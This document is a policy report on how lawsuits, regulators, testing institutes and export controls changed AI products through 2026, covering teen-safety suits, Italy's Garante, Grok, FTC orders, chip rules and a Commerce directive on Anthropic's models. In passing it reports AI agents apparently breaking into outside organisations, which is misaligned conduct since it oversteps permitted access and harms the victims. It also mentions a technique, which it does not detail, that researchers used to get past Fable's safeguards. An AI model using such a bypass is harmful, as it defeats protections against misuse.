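On 26 June the government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had found that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for them, according to IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze That Locked Foreign Users Out*. His department lifted the controls on 30 June. Lutnick credited Anthropic with having "taken steps in close coordination with the US government" to address the risks, according to Financial Express' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's powerful AI models*. CAISI is part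 of the department, so its testers may well have been involved.

Lutnick also said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, which sounds much like preclearance. Trump's order, signed ten days before the export controls, says only that its own testing scheme does not create a preclearance requirement, and Commerce relied on a different power for the controls. A developer can therefore decline a voluntary test, but the government may still be able to restrict its model.

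### Who controls the testers' access

The institutes can test only the models they receive. A company that dislikes a result could refuse the next test, which gives testers a reason to be tactful. When announcing the May agreements, Chris Fall, then CAISI's director, called "independent, rigorous measurement science" essential to understanding frontier AI, but his statement does not give the agency a right to any model. Tom's Hardware notes that CAISI has no permanent legal basis, and that bills to give it one have not passed.

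In a letter published in September 2026, UK AISI disclosed that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that Anthropic gave the institute no explanation. The disclosure is modest evidence of the institute's independence, since an institute that wanted to please Anthropic would have had good reason to withhold it.

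The White House then asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give British testers new models until the US government had reviewed them. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters report, says officials wanted to make sure American systems were secure first. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) notes that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had withheld a model from the institute. Washington had changed its position by October, when Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country that relies on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed" about its permanence.

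The documented interference has thus come from the American government at least as much as from companies. OpenAI even asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. That could reflect a sincere interest in testing, or a preference for a civilian agency over the security officials who gained influence under the June order.

CAISI's independence from politicians is also in doubt. In April, the White House forced out its director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days, reportedly over his ties to the company. Fall replaced him and resigned after a few months. La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, an Associated Press story from November, cites two former officials who say CAISI's staff now report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House could alter or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. Others think being closer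 to the president could bring CAISI more influence and funding. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget.

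## Changes that followed lawsuits and attorney general action

Courts can order a company to change a product, a power the government testing institutes lack, but no court had done so in the main chatbot cases by December 2026. Character.AI and OpenAI added protections for minors soon after families sued them, before any trial. The timing makes the lawsuits a plausible cause, but regulators, legislators and journalists were also pressing both companies in the same weeks.

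| Date | Legal action | Change by the company |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Megan Garcia sues Character.AI over her son's suicide | Suicide-prevention pop-ups and stricter filters for minors |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue Character.AI | A separate model for teenagers |
| August 2025 | Adam Raine's parents sue OpenAI over his suicide | Parental controls in ChatGPT, launched in September |
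| September 2025 | More parents sue Character.AI | An end to open-ended chat for under-18s, announced in October |
| January 2026 | Character.AI settles with Garcia and other families | OpenAI introduces age prediction |
| June 2026 | Florida sues OpenAI | ChatGPT for Teens, launched in August |

### Character.AI

Character.AI's users talk to chatbots with invented personalities, most of which other users created. Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, died in February 2024 at age 14 after a long attachment to one of these chatbots. Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google, claiming that Character.AI did too little to prevent the relationship and responded inadequately when Setzer expressed thoughts of self-harm (Duffy, 2026, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*).

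eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* notes that the company announced its first changes on the day she sued. One was a pop-up that directs users to a suicide prevention line when the system detects certain keywords, as TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations* describes. Character.AI must have done at least some of this work before the filing. It claimed to have been investing heavily in safety for six months, according to Anderson (2024), in *Character.AI Enhances Safety Measures with New Features for User Protection*. It may also have known that a lawsuit was coming.

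The teen model is better evidence that Garcia's suit had an influence. *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (Axios, 2024) reports that the company had developed the model in the previous month, after Garcia sued but mostly before the Texas families did.

Character.AI asked the court to dismiss Garcia's case, arguing that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output as speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed, though she dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, as Futurism reports. She was "not prepared" to treat the output as speech "at this stage", according to the Free Speech Center, but she accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive it. She also ruled that the app was a product for claims about defects in its design "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", as quoted in Law360's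 *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. Under that distinction, a family has a stronger claim about a missing age check than about an idea that a character expressed.

The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, supported Character.AI's position. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls the judge's First Amendment analysis cursory and argues that courts have rejected similar claims against other media for decades. The ruling was preliminary, and the case settled before a higher court reviewed it, so the First Amendment question remains open. The ruling still left the company facing a possible trial.

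Five months later, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for minors. It limited their chat time to two hours a day, then removed the feature by 25 November 2025, and introduced an age-checking system. Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, reports that the company cited questions from regulators and said it wanted to set a precedent for teen safety. Its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, denied that the decision responded to specific safety concerns, according to Creative Collaboration's *Character.AI* (2025).

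Regulators and lawmakers were also applying pressure. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had begun questioning seven chatbot companies, California had just enacted its companion chatbot law, and two senators had proposed a ban on AI companions for minors the day before the announcement. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) mentions both lawmakers and lawsuits. In September, Garcia (2025) had told a Senate hearing about her son's death, so her case also contributed to the political pressure.

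Meta provides a rough comparison. The press reported that its guidelines allowed "romantic or sensual" chats with children, but Meta faced no comparable wrongful-death suit over its chatbots. In October 2025 it announced controls that would let parents block its AI characters, and it suspended teenagers' access to them only in January 2026. Character.AI acted sooner, although chatting with characters was its main business and only a small part of Meta's. That suggests the suits affected how quickly and how strictly Character.AI restricted minors, even if it would eventually have done so anyway.

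The restriction also had gaps. The Kentucky Attorney General sued Character.AI and pointed out that minors could still use other features, including Stories, which the complaint says produced explicit and romantic scenarios. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several families, welcomed the change but asked how the company would verify ages and what would happen to teenagers who suddenly lost a chatbot they depended on.

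On 7 January 2026 Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) says the parties had 90 days to finalise the agreement. CBS News' *AI company, Google settle lawsuit over Florida teen's suicide linked to Character.AI* confirms that the parties did not disclose the terms, so outsiders cannot tell whether the settlement requires Character.AI to keep its limits on minors. A statement from the families' law firm, quoted in Legal Newsline's *Orlando mom whose son took own life settles AI chatbot suit*, praised the company's "innovative and decisive steps" on teen safety, but this is weak evidence that the steps worked because the families had just settled.

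Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and put itself up for sale. The company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" (Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*), but it also had trouble earning money. A buyer could bring back open-ended chat for minors unless the settlement or a statute prevents it.

### OpenAI and the Raine case

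Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025 after extensive conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August for wrongful death, negligence and selling a defective product. They alleged that OpenAI could block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use the same technology in conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). An OpenAI spokesperson told Deseret News (2025) that safeguards can become "less reliable in long interactions" because parts of the model's safety training may degrade. The admission is useful because it identifies a technical fault and was against the company's interest.

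A week after the suit, OpenAI promised parental controls within a month. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) says the work was "already underway" and that the company had begun building features for families earlier that year. This is plausible, because five weeks is a short time to build account linking and train staff to review alerts. But OpenAI also said it was announcing its plans for the next 120 days before the features were ready. The suit therefore probably affected the timing of the controls more than the decision to build them.

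OpenAI released the parental controls on 29 September. *Introducing parental controls* (2025) explains that a parent and a teenager must both agree to link their accounts. Linking reduces the amount of graphic content and sexual, romantic or violent roleplay the teenager sees. Parents can also set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and turn off features such as memory. If the system detects possible self-harm, trained staff review the conversation and contact the parents if they see signs of acute distress. A teenager can unlink the account, but OpenAI notifies the parent.

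OpenAI says that the attorneys general of California and Delaware helped inform its approach. They had written to the company about child safety on 5 September, while reviewing its plans to restructure. That review gave them leverage, so their pressure is a serious alternative to the Raine suit as an explanation for OpenAI's changes. Meta also restricted its chatbots' conversations with teenagers about self-harm in early September, which suggests that OpenAI would have done something similar without being sued. But Meta may also have been reacting to the Raine case, in which case the comparison understates the suit's effect.

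The commercial motive is stronger for age prediction, because a company that wants to sell adult content needs a way to keep children out of it whether or not anyone has sued. OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025) announced the plan on 16 September, the day Garcia testified to the Senate. The system estimates whether a user is under 18 and applies restrictions automatically. When the system launched in January 2026, OpenAI was preparing to allow adult content on ChatGPT, according to Reuters' *OpenAI introduces global age prediction feature on ChatGPT to identify minor accounts* (2026). OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) says that identifying teenagers lets the company "treat adults like adults".

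OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported in February that a court had combined several cases into one California proceeding and that lawyers planned to file more. OpenAI said it would keep improving its technology "independent of any litigation" and announced a feature that lets adult users nominate someone to be notified if the user may need support.

One of the later cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026, after the new controls were in place. His parents say that 23 days before his death he asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life, and that nobody alerted them, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). OpenAI's alerts reach only parents who have linked their accounts, so a family that has never heard of the feature gets no warning. The Habibs want children's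 access restricted until an independent party verifies that ChatGPT is safe.

OpenAI disputes responsibility for these deaths. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports that in the Raine case, the company blamed any harm at least partly on Adam's "misuse" of the product. Families have also sued over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, that killed five children and a teacher in February 2026. Field's *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (2026) reports that the company argues it should not have a psychotherapist's duty to warn the authorities about a credible threat. There appears to have been no verdict in the Raine case by early December 2026, nor any court order that changed ChatGPT.

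### Whether the controls work

Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates technology for children, tested ChatGPT soon after the parental controls arrived. In October 2025 it reported improved safeguards but still rated the product "High Risk" (Common Sense Media, 2025). A broader test that November also covered Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Meta AI. The nonprofit said companies had concentrated on suicide prevention, and it found failures on conditions such as eating disorders and psychosis. The early lawsuits were mostly about suicide, so one would expect this pattern if companies were responding to them.

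ChatGPT for Teens, launched on 18 August 2026, was meant to offer stronger protection by default. According to Ortutay's *Meet OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn't talk about sex or suicide* (2026), it is supposed to block romantic chats and avoid suggesting that the chatbot has feelings. Common Sense Media tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch and rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk" for anyone under 18 in its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026).

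The testers wrote 390 prompts on mental health, and three child psychiatrists judged that 201 of them called for a crisis response. Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* gives the results:

| Response to prompts that needed crisis help | Before the teen version | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a hotline number | 33% | 23% |
| Recommended a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |

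After the launch, the chatbot offered no crisis referral in about a quarter of these cases. Testers also discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour on each of more than a dozen new accounts linked to parents, and the parents received no alerts. Wider testing produced four alerts, from accounts with longer histories, according to Indiana Public Media's *ChatGPT for Teens rated unacceptable risk* (2026). OpenAI replied that alerts start working three hours after a parent links an account. Common Sense Media said this applied to only some of its test accounts.

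Age prediction also performed poorly. Business Today's *ChatGPT for teens may not be as safe as parents think* reports that accounts registered to adults did not switch to the teen version even when testers said they were 13. Some protections worked, such as the refusal of explicit sexual roleplay.

According to the dates in Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*, the first round of tests ended the day before the launch and the second began a week after. The short gap makes it easier to attribute the decline to the new version, but there was no comparison group, and OpenAI might have changed something else in the meantime. An answer without a hotline number isn't always bad. In one case, the chatbot recognised signs of physical danger and told the user to tell their mother and see a paediatrician. The failed alerts are harder to excuse, because parents may rely on them. Common Sense Media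 campaigns on children's safety, but its testing institute receives money from the OpenAI Foundation, so it had some reason to be lenient.

### Attorneys general

State attorneys general began by sending letters to AI companies. On 25 August 2025, the day before the Raine suit was filed, 44 of them warned the companies that they would be held accountable for knowingly harming children. In December, 42 asked for specific measures against flattering and delusional chatbot output, including outside audits. The letters imposed no legal duty, but companies could infer from them what a later complaint was likely to contain.

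Settlements can impose duties, though the published ones are narrower than the letters. In September 2024 Texas settled with Pieces Technologies over accuracy claims for its software, which summarises hospital patients' records. Pieces must now explain how it calculates any accuracy figure it advertises and warn customers about known harmful uses. In July 2025 Massachusetts settled with Earnest, a student lender, over an automated system that allegedly disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. Earnest paid $2.5 million and agreed to test its systems for unfair outcomes. The terms of both settlements are public, unlike those of Character.AI's settlement with the families, so outsiders know what Pieces and Earnest must do.

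Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following Florida. The main accusation, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents. The states also accuse it of designing ChatGPT to build dependency and of collecting children's data without proper consent. The states use the same lawyers, and long passages of their complaints are identical, so these are not eight independent investigations. Many of the claims resemble those that states made against Meta over social media and settled in August 2026.

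Oregon followed on 17 November, seeking at least $2.035 billion based on how many children in the state use or can access ChatGPT. Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026) reports that Oregon uses Common Sense Media's results in its complaint and treats ChatGPT for Teens as a push into the youth market. OpenAI presents it as a safeguard. If Oregon's view prevails, companies will have a reason to test protections for children before advertising them. These suits are too recent to have changed ChatGPT.

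### Conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

Two attorneys general got more from OpenAI without suing it. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2025 it wanted to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, supervise charities and could have challenged the plan. In October 2025, they agreed not to object in return for OpenAI accepting certain conditions.

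Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, set out the main changes at OpenAI in a public statement. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the corporation's directors and can remove them. On safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation and oversees the development and release of models across the company. It can require additional protections or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair cannot sit on the corporation's board but can attend all board meetings.

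OpenAI had already created this committee, and said in September 2024 that the committee could delay a release. The attorneys general therefore deserve more credit for making this arrangement harder to withdraw than for the idea. The committee's powers also don't depend on how OpenAI interprets its safety framework, so it could have demanded safeguards against misalignment in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

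That release went ahead, so the committee either found the existing protections adequate or chose not to intervene. It is also unclear whether the committee played a part in shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. The committee's independence is limited, since most of the foundation's directors may also sit on the corporation's board. The conditions required only that two of them, including the committee's chair, be off that board within a year.

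Elon Musk, an early backer of OpenAI, challenged its move away from its original form in a private lawsuit. A jury rejected his $150 billion claim in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The attorneys general had a stronger position because they don't need to have suffered a loss to exercise their authority over charities.

### Why private suits rarely address catastrophic risk

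A private plaintiff in an American federal court must have standing, which requires an actual or imminent injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court held that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending". Someone who fears that a future model might help terrorists make a virus would struggle to meet that test. State courts have their own rules on standing, but a negligence claim still requires harm.

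Garcia and the Raines could each identify a victim and produce records of the victim's conversations with a chatbot, but OpenAI still disputes that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. Causation would be harder to prove after a biological attack. The attacker might have used several models, textbooks and a laboratory, and the plaintiffs would have to show that one company's model made a difference. Compensation after a pandemic would also far exceed what any developer could pay, so the threat of a lawsuit deters developers less than the size of the harm would justify.

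Liability could still affect a developer's decisions before anyone is hurt, since companies and their insurers can anticipate lawsuits. This effect is hard to observe, and the chatbot cases offer little evidence of it, since Character.AI and OpenAI introduced their most visible protections for minors after teenagers had died.

The 2026 intrusions partly close the gap between the two kinds of harm, because an organisation that OpenAI's agents hacked has already been injured and could sue. State attorneys general can also use consumer protection law against misleading safety claims without waiting for a catastrophe. The October complaints cite the Hugging Face incident, and Iowa's includes a separate count over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. If that count succeeds, a court might set conditions on testing inside a frontier company, which no private suit over a chatbot death has done.

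## Changes that followed privacy, consumer protection and export control action

In 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, got OpenAI to change ChatGPT in about four weeks, using a privacy law that the EU had adopted six years before ChatGPT was released. Regulators elsewhere have since applied laws on online safety, unfair business practices and military exports to AI companies. Regulators could act quickly because these laws already had penalties and staff to enforce them, but it was often unclear whether the laws covered as much as the regulators claimed.

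### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing personal data for ChatGPT in the country (Liguori and Foco, 2023, *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing*). *Stop to ChatGPT by the Italian SA* (Otto Schmidt, 2023) reproduces the authority's reasons: OpenAI did not tell people that it was collecting their data, it had no apparent legal basis for training on that data, and ChatGPT sometimes gave inaccurate information about people. OpenAI had 20 days to report what it had done in response or risk a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover.

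The Italian privacy regulator's order was temporary and concerned data, so it did not ban ChatGPT. OpenAI itself withdrew the chatbot from Italy but maintained that it followed all privacy laws, according to WilmerHale's *Italy's Privacy Regulator Takes Action Against ChatGPT* (2023).

On 11 April the Garante set out what OpenAI had to do by the end of the month to get the order lifted. ChatGPT returned on 28 April with several changes, most of them listed in Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*:

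- People could read an expanded privacy policy before they signed up.
- European users could fill in a form to keep their conversations out of the training data.
- People could ask OpenAI to erase information about them that they considered inaccurate.
- New users in Italy had to pass an age check.

The Garante's influence is unusually easy to establish because it published its demands first and OpenAI met them before the deadline. The age check is the best evidence, because ThePrint reports that OpenAI offered it in Italy, where the regulator had complained about the lack of one. Some other changes applied beyond Italy, and ANSA (2023) quotes the Garante as saying that OpenAI had also given more information to some users outside Europe.

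The changes gave people more information and some choice, but they did not require OpenAI to retrain the model or remove what it had already learned. The form for objecting to training was burdensome because people had to supply evidence that ChatGPT had processed their data, including the relevant prompts. The Garante had at first asked only that users declare they were over 18, and a child could easily lie about that.

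The later fine achieved much less. In December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI for training ChatGPT without an adequate legal basis and failing to inform users properly. It also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media, according to Lewis Silkin's *OpenAI faces €15 million fine as the Italian Garante strikes again* (2025). A court in Rome suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it a year later. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15m fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) confirms that the annulment also cancelled the campaign requirement.

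ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) explains that the court decided only that the Garante lacked jurisdiction, not whether OpenAI had broken the law. Under EU privacy law, the authority in the country where a company has its main European office normally leads cases that affect several countries. OpenAI had no such office in March 2023, so Italy could act alone. By the time the Garante adopted the fine, OpenAI had set one up in Ireland, so the Irish authority would normally lead.

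### Sexualised images made with Grok

In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by xAI, to edit photographs of women to show them in bikinis or underwear. Some of the pictures showed children. Grok posted the results publicly, often in reply to the person in the photograph.

On 9 January 2026, X limited image generation through its public Grok account to paying subscribers. The main effect was that people had to pay to create abusive images. Indonesia and Malaysia then blocked Grok altogether. On 12 January, Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation under the Online Safety Act, which allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. California's attorney general announced an investigation two days later.

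X made its main changes on 14 January. It stopped the Grok account worldwide from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing. In countries where such images are illegal, it also blocked users from generating new images of real people in bikinis or underwear. Malaysia and Indonesia restored access within about three weeks, after X offered further assurances.

X went further where the images were illegal, which suggests that the law mattered as well as the bad publicity. It is much harder to say which regulator mattered most, because several acted in the same week and app stores may also have put pressure on X. The European Commission's formal proceedings cannot explain the changes because they opened only on 26 January, although the Commission had already ordered X to preserve documents about Grok.

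The changes were also incomplete. After X announced the changes, Reuters reporters tested Grok and told it that the people in the photographs had not consented. In the first round, Grok still produced sexualised images in response to 45 of 55 requests. Its public account had largely stopped posting such images, so the pressure worked best on the publicly visible part of the product.

### Federal Trade Commission orders

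The FTC enforces a general US ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, and has used this power to make companies delete both the data they misused and the AI models they trained on it. Deleting only the data would let a company keep most of the benefit of misusing it.

The FTC alleged that Everalbum, a photo storage company, had misled users about when it would apply facial recognition to their photographs, and had used some of those photographs to develop recognition technology. Under a 2021 settlement, Everalbum had to delete the models it had built with users' photographs. In 2022 the company formerly called Weight Watchers paid $1.5 million and agreed to destroy algorithms derived from the data of children who had used its weight-loss app without their parents' consent.

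These were small, specialised models. A frontier model costs far more to train, so its developer would have more reason to fight a deletion order. It also draws on data from a huge number of sources, so the FTC would find it harder to show which models were trained on the misused data. Still, the orders show that an American regulator can get a model destroyed without a law on AI.

In December 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid accepted an FTC order banning it from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. Rite Aid had used the technology to look for suspected shoplifters, and the FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches. Employees followed customers, searched them or accused them of theft. Rite Aid said it had stopped using the system more than three years earlier, so the ban only prevented the company from using it again. Rite Aid closed its last stores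 in October 2025, which left the ban with little practical effect.

The FTC can also undo its own orders. In 2024 it ordered Rytr, which sold an AI writing tool, to stop offering a feature that could generate detailed customer reviews with no basis in the user's experience. In December 2025 a new majority set the order aside, deciding that the complaint had not shown a violation of the law and that the order burdened AI innovation. Two Republican commissioners had opposed the case from the start, so the reversal came more from a change of control at the agency than from new facts about Rytr.

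The inquiry into companion chatbots, which began in September 2025, required Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test for harm to children and make money from users' engagement. It does not accuse the companies of wrongdoing or require them to change a product, but it is one plausible cause of Character.AI's decision to end open-ended chat for minors.

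In September 2026 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was also investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI laboratories. The investigation could lead to an order about how a frontier developer describes or conducts its safety work. A company might change its behaviour before then for fear of such an order, but outsiders would struggle to tell whether it was responding to the investigation or to that summer's intrusions.

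### Why chip controls might reduce risk

Training a frontier model requires many thousands of advanced chips, which only a few companies can design or manufacture. A government that controls the sale of these chips can therefore limit who trains such a model, which is much harder to do by controlling knowledge or software. The United States has used this power mainly against China.

Two arguments support treating chip controls as safety measures. Fewer organisations could build a model capable of helping with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and American developers with a secure lead could spend more time on testing. The second argument depends on how developers use that lead, since they could also use it to build stronger models, and the controls do not require them to test anything. The AI systems that broke into other organisations in 2026 belonged to American companies with legal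 access to as many chips as they could buy.

The government's stated purpose is also narrower than AI safety. It says its latest rule aims to stop foreign actors from using American computing power to threaten "U.S. national security and foreign policy interests" (quoted in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026).

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that the controls are counterproductive because excluding Nvidia from China gives its Chinese rival Huawei a protected market in which to improve. Huang has an obvious commercial interest, but *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, an opinion article in The Business Times, considers this the strongest argument against tighter controls. If Huawei catches up, the United States will have less influence over Chinese developers. Chip controls are best described as a safeguard against misuse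 by foreign militaries, with an uncertain effect on accidents and on how careful developers are.

### Chip controls from 2022 to 2026

The first broad export controls, in October 2022, covered chips above a certain performance. Nvidia designed slower versions for China, and the Biden administration tightened the limits a year later to include them. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek still released a competitive model, DeepSeek-R1, built with the chips it could get.

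That same month, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips in most of the world and controlled the export of some model weights. This was the closest the chip rules came to regulating models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026. The rule had "never been enforced", according to the rescission quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

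The administration also loosened controls on direct sales to China. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, a more powerful chip than any it had previously allowed, to approved Chinese customers in exchange for 25% of the revenue. Lau and colleagues describe licensing records released by the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which show that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026. Tencent could buy 150,000 of them and Alibaba 75,000. The Pentagon has since classed both as Chinese military companies.

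Nvidia and AMD had not delivered any of these chips by that date, and Nvidia later said it had stopped H200 shipments to China. The approvals therefore greatly loosened export controls but had not added to China's computing power by May. Restricted chips reached China by other routes. Huang conceded this to congressional investigators on 1 December, according to Representative Gregory Meeks, but Huang maintained that Nvidia had never knowingly sold restricted chips to a customer it expected to divert them.

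Chinese companies could also avoid the controls by renting chips in data centres abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) addressed this with an interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule measures computing power by total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its score is about 15,840 (990 × 16).

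Exporters now need a licence to ship advanced chips to a data centre if they know it gives companies based in China, or in other countries under an American arms embargo, access to more than 12 million units of processing performance, equivalent to about 750 H100s. A company running 750 H100s at 40% of their maximum speed would need more than ten years to reach the 10^26 operations at which California's SB 53 applies. The rule therefore restricts clusters far smaller than those that train frontier models.

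National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that separate data centres count together if they share work, so a customer cannot avoid the rule by dividing one training run between two buildings. The rule can also apply to chips already abroad. If a data centre in Malaysia begins renting out enough of its existing chips to a Chinese company, its owner needs a licence. Operators that already have such customers must get a licence within 90 days or face restrictions on future supplies.

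Chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, with an exception for American companies. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as software that suggests products in an online shop.

The Commerce Department's actions were rather inconsistent. It licensed hundreds of thousands of chips for sale to Chinese companies, then required a licence for renting those companies the equivalent of 750 chips. BIS (2026) stated that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed the bureau to issue it, which suggests the pressure for tighter controls came from outside Commerce. The rule also followed a scandal over Nvidia's links to Megaspeed, a Singaporean data centre company accused of helping China get restricted chips. Commerce put Megaspeed on its list of restricted companies four days after the rule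 took effect.

Congress was considering further restrictions in the annual defence bill. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported on 4 December that congressional leaders and the relevant committee chairs had agreed to attach three measures:

- The AI Overwatch Act would stop sales to China of chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which is more advanced than the H200. It would also restrict remote access to such chips.
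- The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have a way of tracking their location or keeping an inventory of them.
- The Match Act would further restrict sales of chipmaking equipment, after a period of negotiation with allies.

When Eastland wrote, the final text had not appeared and neither chamber had passed it. The length of the ban on Blackwell chips was also uncertain, since Eastland gives it as at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe the revised bill as permanent. The agreement makes the restrictions likely, but they could still be removed. Nvidia and the White House got a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, removed from the previous year's bill.

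### The directive against Mythos and Fable

In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to finished AI models. Anthropic had already voluntarily restricted an earlier version of Mythos. On 9 June the company released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of organisations working on cyber defence.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic on the evening of 12 June that no foreign national anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could have access to either model without a licence. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, says the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, but reports no explanation of why the restriction was necessary. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) says Anthropic had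 roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no quick way to check nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The legal basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two main problems. The department had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, as opposed to the model's weights or source code. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS authority over remote access to controlled technology, and the bill would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that authority.

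A customer called Legion LegalTech sued on the grounds that the directive exceeded the department's powers. It dropped the case once Anthropic restored access, so no court ruled on whether the department had the power it claimed. (Spencer Fane represented the customer, which may explain some of its criticism of the directive.)

The directive lasted 18 days for Fable and 14 for the selected organisations that Lutnick allowed to use Mythos again. His letter of 30 June lifted the remaining controls and recorded Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing current and future models, and report malicious activity. The department reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

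According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company also trained a new classifier that blocks, in over 99% of cases, the technique Amazon's researchers had used to get past Fable's protections. Fable sends blocked requests to a less capable model. Anthropic says CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier also interferes with harmless coding requests more often.

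The directive almost certainly caused this change, but the change may not have made anyone much safer. Anthropic gave the exploit task from Amazon's report to eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them completed it. Anthropic had a strong incentive to play down the problem, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed a letter calling the threat overstated. The government published no evidence to the contrary.

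Anthropic's commitments could be more valuable than the classifier. The company promised the government earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards planned for them. It also assigned staff to work with government testers. Anthropic described these promises as a mix of existing work and new proposals, so the directive deserves credit for only some of them. Their exact terms in the agreement with the Commerce Department are not public.

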